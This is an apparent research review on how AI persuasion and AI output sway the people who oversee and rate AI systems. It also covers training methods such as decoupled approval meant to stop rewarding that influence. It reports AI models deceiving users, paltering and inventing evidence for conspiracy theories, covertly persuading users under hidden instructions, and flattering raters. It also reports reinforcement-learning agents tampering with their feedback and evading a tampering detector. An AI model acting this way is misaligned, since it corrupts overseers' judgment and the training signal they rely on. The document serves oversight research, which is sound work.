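Few people have judged AI debaters, but tens of thousands have taken part in experiments where an AI talked with them to try to change their opinion. These experiments were mostly about politics and conspiracy theories, and the participants were not supervising anything. The results are still relevant to oversight because they measure how far a conversation can change someone's beliefs, which is one of the main ways an AI could influence an overseer's judgment.

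### Contests with human persuaders

In earlier experiments, AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with people. On average, the two differed by 0.02 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain, but the results varied a great deal between studies. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

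*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in conversation and compared them with much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

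Compared with the control group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Every group of people did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

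The debaters included four world champions. They picked the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people may behave differently when larger sums are at stake.

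People have more reason to hold on to their views in elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. According to Nature Asia, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning was not enough to protect them.

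### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead mainly to the amount of information it can deliver. Their debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

To close the gap, the researchers first had 43 of the debaters spend about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, but chance could explain the improvement, and the AI still led by 4.1 points in that experiment. The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI could still change people's opinions under these limits, since it did as well as people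 who moved them by almost ten points.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 before. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. These are correlations between group averages, and the restriction changed length and speed at the same time, so they can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. But participants were poor at noticing false claims. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the participant's feeling that their partner had lied was only 0.05.

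Designers of oversight methods can limit message length, as Kenton and colleagues had to do to stop their AI critic from winning every debate. The drug-trial reviewer is harder to protect this way, because no useful report on a trial fits into 55 words.

### Arguing for something false

A persuasive AI would be less of a problem for oversight if true arguments were naturally more convincing than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in a study of 3,996 Americans, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

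The first three of their four studies used versions of GPT-4o:

| AI and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard model, free to lie | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard model, told to argue accurately | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

When the AI could lie, its average effect did not differ significantly between arguing for people's theories and arguing against them. However, very large changes were more common when it argued for the truth. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

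Telling the AI to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but barely reduced its success at debunking them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it argued for the theory as instructed, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, largely by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The published abstract of the breast cancer trial misled readers in a similar way. A reviewer who checks such an argument sentence by sentence may find nothing wrong with it.

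The fourth study compared newer models that had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Since the other three models could mislead participants, the advantage for truth came from how developers had built the models. An oversight method can't rely on this advantage, because the overseer's verdicts are supposed to make the AI honest.

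Participants' ratings of the AI would also have been an unreliable reward. In the first study, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from the arguments in favor. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, the AI that argued against the theories got slightly better ratings.

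### Factual questions with money at stake

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and nobody paid those participants to be right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up closest to oversight. In a quiz, 888 people answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone. The others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who was paid for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The rules forbade web searches.

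| Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders was 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 points for wrong ones, so better persuasion mostly helped the wrong answers. This shows how persuasive skill could distort a training signal. We can't tell directly from this table how much being true makes an answer more persuasive, because quiz takers already knew some of the answers.

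If we treat each agreement as a reviewer's approval, a policy that is right 70% of the time and argues as well as the human persuaders would be approved about 70% of the time (0.7 × 85.1% + 0.3 × 35.4%). A policy that argues as well as Claude would be approved just as often if it were right only 57% of the time. Accuracy still raises the approval rate, because people accept right answers far more often than wrong ones, but a policy can make up for being 13 points less accurate by being more persuasive.

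### How long a changed belief lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

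A correction can work much faster. Costello and colleagues told the misled participants what the AI had done, and a second AI then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The second AI had the advantage of being told that the first had lied, and nobody can tell a real overseer that in advance.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

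In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject that the AI was told to argue about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before any persuasion began.

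The researchers then split the users into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, each user in one of these groups also had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

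Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth effect was about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the effect of the open conversation was 21 points. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the stealth effect grew over time.

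The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This scarcity only partly explains the weak result, because even among people who received at least one persuasive mention because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

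Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Users who had the open conversation noticed the persuasion far more but still changed their minds, so people can notice persuasion without resisting it.

### The skeptics' case

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects outside the laboratory and finds very little. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of them replied. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

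Tadepalli also says that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because many things affect an election and an AI-generated advertisement is very different from a 14-minute conversation.

Linch gives real-world evidence more weight than the experiments. His best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability falls between that of an average person and an average professional. But he also describes AI doing very well outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of human users for changing minds. Some of them lied, for example by posing as a trauma counselor.

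This success fits the skeptics' explanation, because people who post on that forum have asked for arguments and intend to read them.

### Overseers have to pay attention

An overseer is in much the same position as someone who posts on that forum. Voters can ignore a text message, and chatbot users can change the subject, but an overseer has to read the AI's report before giving a verdict on it. The attention that skeptics consider the main limit on persuasion is therefore part of the overseer's job. When an overseer reads all of an AI's work, the open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues is a closer comparison than the eight weeks of passing remarks.

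Another protection that overseers have, and most survey participants lacked, is a reason to get the answer right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested 3,132 people on difficult questions, using deliberately wrong AI advice. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people rely on the advice less and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. This matters for training because a reviewer who says "I can't tell" keeps a bad label out of the data.

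Many of the questions that overseers judge also have a right answer. A reviewer who approves a false result has made a mistake, while someone who changes their mind about a policy has not necessarily made one. The reviewer's existing knowledge can help them avoid that mistake. In the quiz, people rejected Claude's wrong answers slightly more often than they accepted them. But developers need scalable oversight for questions that overseers don't know enough to judge on their own. On those questions, overseers resemble the participants in the conspiracy study, who were uncertain before the conversation began.

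Checking facts should help more, but the quiz did not allow it. A reviewer with access to the patient records could look up the death rates and find that the conclusion had left them out. But if an AI makes 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes, a reviewer who needs five minutes per claim would take about three hours to check them all. Checking each claim would also miss paltering, which misleads people with true statements.

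It is less clear how much experience protects people. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less, people who trusted AI changed theirs more, and people with more education changed theirs slightly less. An experienced reviewer may well use AI every day and also trust it, so for that reviewer the first two correlations point in opposite directions. Medical training did not fully protect the clinicians who read abstracts with spin.

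Overseers also know that they are dealing with an AI, which may make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All the replies came from a language model, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with another person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed, so they may have seen no point in arguing with it. A reviewer has a different reason to look for objections, because the job is to judge the report, not to change the AI's mind. No one has tested whether this is enough to make reviewers argue back as much as they would with a person.

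The experiments may also understate how persuasive a policy could learn to be, because the AIs in them mostly followed written instructions to persuade. Simon describes an earlier British study, with more than 42,000 participants and 19 language models, in which additional training for persuasion affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Training on an overseer's approval could have a similar effect, even if no one intended it.

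Such training might favor persuasion that is hard to notice. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 stealth conversations and generated a second reply to each, using the instructions for open persuasion. A reward model that predicts users' preferences scored the stealth replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. They did not report scores for neutral replies, so the result does not show that training would reward stealth persuasion over no persuasion.

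### Single verdicts and lasting standards

A single verdict is already in the training data by the time the effect on the judge's beliefs fades, so it makes little difference to that verdict whether the effect lasts. The relevant findings are the immediate ones: the 13 points in the contests with human persuaders, the 0.36 standard deviations after one open conversation, and the wrong answers that quiz takers accepted.

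Larger immediate effects are also easier for training to find. Suppose two styles of report are equally good, but human judges approve one about half the time and the other more often. If the difference is 21 percentage points, the usual statistical test needs about 90 verdicts on each style to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the difference is 1 point, the test needs about 39,000 on each. Reinforcement learning does not run such tests, but it has to learn from the same noisy verdicts, so it should learn strong persuasion from a modest number of them much more easily than the slight influence of a passing remark.

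There is much less evidence about the lasting effect of many conversations, which is what matters for an overseer's standards. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that one conversation has little lasting effect, but they leave repeated conversations to future research. The stealth experiment lasted eight weeks, but users had on average only two or three conversations in which basic income came up. We can't infer from its weekly surveys how hundreds of full-length reports would affect a reviewer.

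Repeated exposure to an AI's arguments may even make people more careful. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. They suggest that people complied less after seeing that the AI was unreliable. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A reviewer would have far less warning about a drug-trial AI that misled them in one report out of fifty.

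A conversation with an AI may also change beliefs that it didn't address. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, the conversations changed belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, in the same direction as the AI's argument. Trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale among people the AI had argued *into* a theory, more than among those it had argued out of one. The researchers measured both changes right after the conversation, so they may fade as quickly as the rest. But a reviewer who trusts AI a little more after being misled would also trust the next report a little more, whichever policy wrote it.

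## How AI output influences the people who rate it

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the AI to change people's minds. But an AI that just answers a question can also shift a reviewer's verdict, because the reviewer expects it to be right, sees its answer before forming a view, or likes how it writes.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the main study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, after reading them, and again after searching the web for about 20 minutes.

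GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People became more confident in its answers after reading them, and more confident again after searching the web. Their confidence rose even when the answers were wrong, though by less than when the answers were right. The group that got no further help reached 74% accuracy after 20 minutes of research per question, no better than if they had accepted every answer. One participant who could not work out a legal question sided with the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

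Some of this extra confidence is reasonable. Suppose a search exposes 30% of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% confident and finds nothing against the answer should become 81% confident. But if they find evidence that the answer is wrong, their confidence should drop to zero, so average confidence in *wrong* answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. In the study it rose, which suggests that people read too much into evidence that fitted the AI's answer. However, GPT-4 got only twelve questions wrong, and those may have been unusually misleading. All the participants also heard the same description of the AI, so we can't tell how much that description contributed.

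Half of the participants also received six research questions, suggested by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. These suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were 73% accurate, and in the first of two waves they did slightly but significantly worse than the others. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts expected on average only 39% of the suggestions to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Most of the suggestions therefore directed people's attention to places where they would not find GPT-4's mistake.

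In an earlier study, Recchia and colleagues tried a different remedy with 192 people, who each chatted with GPT-3.5 about four questions. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They then moved less towards the answer the AI favored, multiplying that answer's odds by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Their stated probabilities were less accurate than the other group's, because they trusted the AI less even though it was right three times out of four.

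These results also cast doubt on the encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that on the exam questions, people did best when they didn't consult the AI, and longer conversations went with more wrong answers, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations. People could still have beaten both the AI and people working alone by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the AI knows everything they know. This doesn't explain the results on the questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full.

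### Seeing the AI's suggestion first

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly suggestions influence people's later judgments. They hired 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines in New York, with themes such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some labelers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by an AI.

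| New York excerpts, suggestions from GPT-4 | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last row shows that GPT-4's labels, which were the same in both columns, scored far higher when the people who set the standard had seen them first. Llama 3.1's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen its suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference to how many they accepted.

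The suggestions did not save time, but people who saw them felt more confident. These people failed the check questions no more often than those who didn't, so a company relying on such checks would not have noticed anything.

Anchoring may not explain the whole change. With 20 possible themes, people working alone probably overlooked some that applied, and the AI's suggestions could have reminded them. Because these questions have no agreed right answer, the experiment can't separate useful reminders from undue influence. Either way, the labels are no longer an independent measure of the AI that suggested them.

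### Showing a verdict or showing the evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people who check facts in AI-written text. The AI fact-checker in the study searched the web, quoted sources, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

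The researchers gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output for such sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, so there was no clear gain overall. Only the version that showed search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. It raised overall accuracy on these sentences to 73.3%.

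Showing two opposing AI arguments also avoided over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy, possibly because raters ignored both.

The best form of help changed as raters gained practice. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores now made raters significantly less accurate. A company that tested its review process only once, with new reviewers, could therefore keep an assistant that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

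*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar effect when people checked AI answers against a document. An AI explanation made them rely more on the answers than the document alone did, and they were worse at detecting errors. People who rely on a wrong explanation often don't feel unsure. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who had help checking claims rated their confidence in their wrong judgments above 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

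Research on older kinds of automation found the same problem. Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarized by Ghanem, found that people stop checking a machine that is usually right. This complacency affected experts as well as novices, and training and instructions did little to prevent it. People's attention recovered when the machine's reliability varied.

Reviewers' complacency makes it harder to train away an AI's remaining mistakes. Suppose 5% of an AI's reports contain a serious error. If the reviewer catches 60% of these errors, eliminating them all would raise the approval rate by 3 percentage points. If years of good reports have made the reviewer careless and they catch only 20%, eliminating the errors would raise the approval rate by 1 point. A small improvement in style could then raise approval more than eliminating every serious error.

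### Confident and long answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to write either assertively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who marked errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written normally, although the researchers had found fewer.

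Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings from 1 to 5. Good answers may tend to sound more assertive, so this correlation does not show that tone caused the ratings. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is stronger evidence that tone influenced raters, although the researchers knew what they were testing.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) suggests that tone can also be useful. When researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training on approval would work against this, because the policy gets less reward for cautious wording even when the caution is justified.

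Length has a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer of two answers, and cites a finding that RLHF greatly amplifies this preference even when it is slight. But longer answers are sometimes better. In one study the paper cites, two methods of removing the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people found a long answer useful, or at least preferred one.

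The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant or credible. Evaluators might likewise judge a drug-trial report to be better because it has sixty citations.

Factors other than the text of an answer can influence the people who rate it. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from two language models, and warns that a faster response may seem more reliable. If so, a company could raise a model's rating by running it on faster computers.

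### Agreement with the rater

Raters may also prefer answers that share their views, as Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a policy more sycophantic. Let p be the share of answers in which the policy agrees with a user's false belief before training. For weak optimization, training changes this share by about

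β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the policy towards high reward. The effect disappears if the policy never agrees with the false belief before training, because training then has no agreeing answers to reinforce.

Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores half a point more than every answer that corrects them, and the policy starts by agreeing 30% of the time. By the exact version of the formula, that share rises to 41% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 4, although the raters' preference is the same in both cases. If the policy starts by agreeing only 1% of the time, the share rises to 7% even with the stronger optimization.

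When optimization is strong, average rewards can be a poor guide to how a model's behavior will change. Even if correcting the user earns more on average, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make the model flatter users more. The theorem holds for any feature of an answer, including a confident tone or a long appendix.

It is less clear how much human raters favor agreement. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people preferred the more sycophantic version of an answer only about 50% of the time, while AI evaluators preferred it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI could therefore strengthen the preference for sycophantic answers.

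### Raters who ask an AI

Human raters sometimes ask an AI for the verdict they submit. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that less experienced researchers often miss it. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted to using them for open-ended questions.

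These figures are for written answers. Choosing the better of two reports takes less effort than writing, so raters may be less tempted to ask an AI. But if they did, this would be harder to detect, because they leave no text to check for signs of AI use.

If 34% of raters did use AI and a company took the majority vote of three raters, at least two of the three would be using AI in about 27% of votes. If they all copied the same chatbot's verdict, that verdict would decide those votes. The chatbot might also be related to the model being trained, and AI judges tend to favor models that make mistakes like their own.

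Researchers most often tried to prevent workers from using AI by warning them against it, although a warning can also give them the idea. Others disabled copying and pasting, which makes cheating less convenient but still possible. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell whether someone used AI to write an answer.

### Raters taught to fit the formula

Designers influence raters too. Reward modeling assumes a formula that connects a person's choices with what they value, but people don't always choose as the formula predicts. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit the formula better.

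Their participants compared short routes in a driving game. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the route with more points so far. Another formula assumes that people prefer the route with fewer bad decisions, even if the good decisions have not earned points yet. The researchers use the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a mistake either way.

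They tried three ways of steering people towards one formula or the other:

- **Showing the numbers.** About 40 people per group saw each route's points or a measure of its bad decisions. Their choices moved significantly towards the formula that used the number they saw.
- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two numbers. This also worked, but when people then had to judge a different game, only the training on points still had a significant effect.
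- **Changing the question.** Nine people per group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", "Which path reflects better decision-making?" or simply "Which path do you prefer?" The effects were small, and only the question about outcomes had a significant one.

Most of these changes improved the learned rewards. An exception was training people to count points, which made their choices fit the formula better but produced a worse reward model.

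The question that raters are asked affects what training rewards, although this influence does not come from the policy and the policy cannot increase it by writing differently. A drug-trial reviewer asked which report is more useful might pick the one with a clear, favorable conclusion, but might choose differently if asked which one reflects better statistical decisions.

Raters also sometimes change their own standards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training an AI overrode their usual judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

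### Which effects favor one policy

Some of these effects cancel out. If a reviewer rates everything c points too high, the formula for comparisons gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ([r(a) + c] − [r(b) + c]) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

An effect on raters pushes training in a particular direction only if it depends on something that differs between the outputs. Extra points given equally to both reports don't change which one wins. Mistakes unrelated to the differences between the reports, such as those of a tired reviewer who reads them in random order, make the signal noisier but don't favor either report.

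| Effect | Adds noise or a constant bias if | Favors one policy if |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | The reviewer trusts both policies equally, and their mistakes are equally hard to find | One has a better reputation, or its mistakes are harder to find |
| Anchoring | The first suggestion has nothing to do with either policy | One of the policies, or a model similar to it, made the suggestion |
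| Tone, length and agreement | Both policies use them equally | One uses them more |
| Raters' use of AI | They copy unrelated mistakes from many models | They use one model that prefers a particular policy's answers |
| Wording of the question | Both policies do equally well on what it asks about | It asks about something that one policy does better |

During reinforcement learning, reviewers often compare two outputs from the same policy. They then trust the source of both equally, so confirmation bias mainly weakens the training signal by letting mistakes through. Tone, length and agreement can vary between outputs of a single policy, and training can reinforce whichever version reviewers prefer. The effects of these traits on ratings are therefore the most likely to push a policy in the wrong direction.

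Trust matters more when a company compares an old policy with a new one. If reviewers know which is which and expect the new one to be better, they may find fewer of its mistakes.

### Judging first, blind rating and planted errors

One remedy is for reviewers to form their own judgment before they see the AI's. Ghanem cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance, but it does not eliminate the problem. In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, everyone stated a probability before seeing the AI's answer and still moved towards it. Those studies had no group that skipped this step, so they can't show how much it helped.

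Judging before seeing the AI's answer also requires a reviewer who can form a useful judgment alone. In the study with GPT-3.5, people's first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A drug-trial reviewer can't judge a report before reading it, but could look up the main outcome in the patient records and write down a conclusion before reading the AI's, though this takes extra time on every report.

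Blind rating hides who or what produced an answer, which should reduce the effect of a policy's reputation. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels bias people's judgments of faulty arguments more than they bias language models' judgments. Tone and length can still influence blind raters, and the evaluators who approved more wrong answers from a model after RLHF didn't know which version they were judging. Blind rating also hides useful information, since a reviewer who knows that a policy often invents references can check them more carefully.

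A company can also plant errors in some reports and count how many the reviewer finds. This gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, and the company can use it to measure how much they depend on the AI. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors they miss. If a reviewer misses 50% of the AI's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the reviewer is especially likely to miss the kinds of mistakes the AI makes. To calculate the ratio, the company needs to know about AI errors its reviewer missed, so someone else has to audit a sample thoroughly.

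Planted errors are only useful if they are as hard to find as real ones. Hosking and colleagues planted answers that belonged to a different question, and people correctly rated them lower over 97% of the time. Annotators recruited the same way missed factual errors in confident answers. The high score showed that raters were paying attention, but not that they could resist a confident tone.

Experts have to spend time writing realistic planted errors, and a company needs many of them to measure a reviewer's miss rate precisely. If a reviewer misses 3 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate is about 7% to 65%. If they miss 30 out of 100, it is still about 21% to 40%. The company also has to keep any mistaken approvals of planted errors out of the training data. Reviewers who expect planted errors may start rejecting sound reports.

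## Training methods that stop rewarding influence

Blind rating, AI critics and planted errors are meant to make the overseer's verdict harder to sway. Another group of methods leaves the overseer just as easy to sway but aims to stop rewarding the AI for it, so that training does not reinforce influence. Most of these methods remove the reward for changing the overseer's *later* verdicts, and few address an answer that persuades the overseer while they are rating it.

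### Rating an action the AI did not take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback on an action arrives after the AI has taken it. If the action corrupts the feedback, training reinforces the corruption. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose asking for feedback about a different action:

1. The AI observes the situation s.
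2. It draws two actions from its current policy, a and k, independently of each other.
3. It carries out a, which may corrupt the feedback.
4. The overseer rates k.
5. Training makes k more or less likely, depending on the rating, and does not reinforce a.

The update rule is

θ_new = θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, α is the step size, d is the recorded rating of k, and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy picks k. The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely, so a higher rating moves the policy further that way. The rating is an approval score that is supposed to account for all the later consequences of k, so the AI only has to maximize the rating for the current step.

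The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that tampering affects all queries equally. If the correct rating for k is δ(k), the recorded rating must be δ(k) + c, where c can depend on a but not on k. Tampering then gives every possible query the same boost on average. Since the queries' probabilities must add up to one, a shared boost makes none of them more likely.

Suppose the drug-trial AI can either analyze the data, which deserves 1 point, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to the next rating in the database. It currently does each half the time.

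| Average recorded rating | Ordinary training | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing the data | 1 | 6 (half 1, half 11) |
| Pressing the button | 10 | 5 (half 0, half 10) |

With decoupled approval, analyzing the data scores one point higher than the other action, which is the correct difference. The ten extra points become noise, so the AI needs more ratings to learn which action is better.

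Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
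| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from training agents on approval and having them look only one step ahead, before decoupling was added. These agents threw the blocks around when they came across them but did not seek them out. Adding decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. With Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

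The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. For an agent that had not trained against it, the detector fired in 98% of episodes. The agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered undetected.

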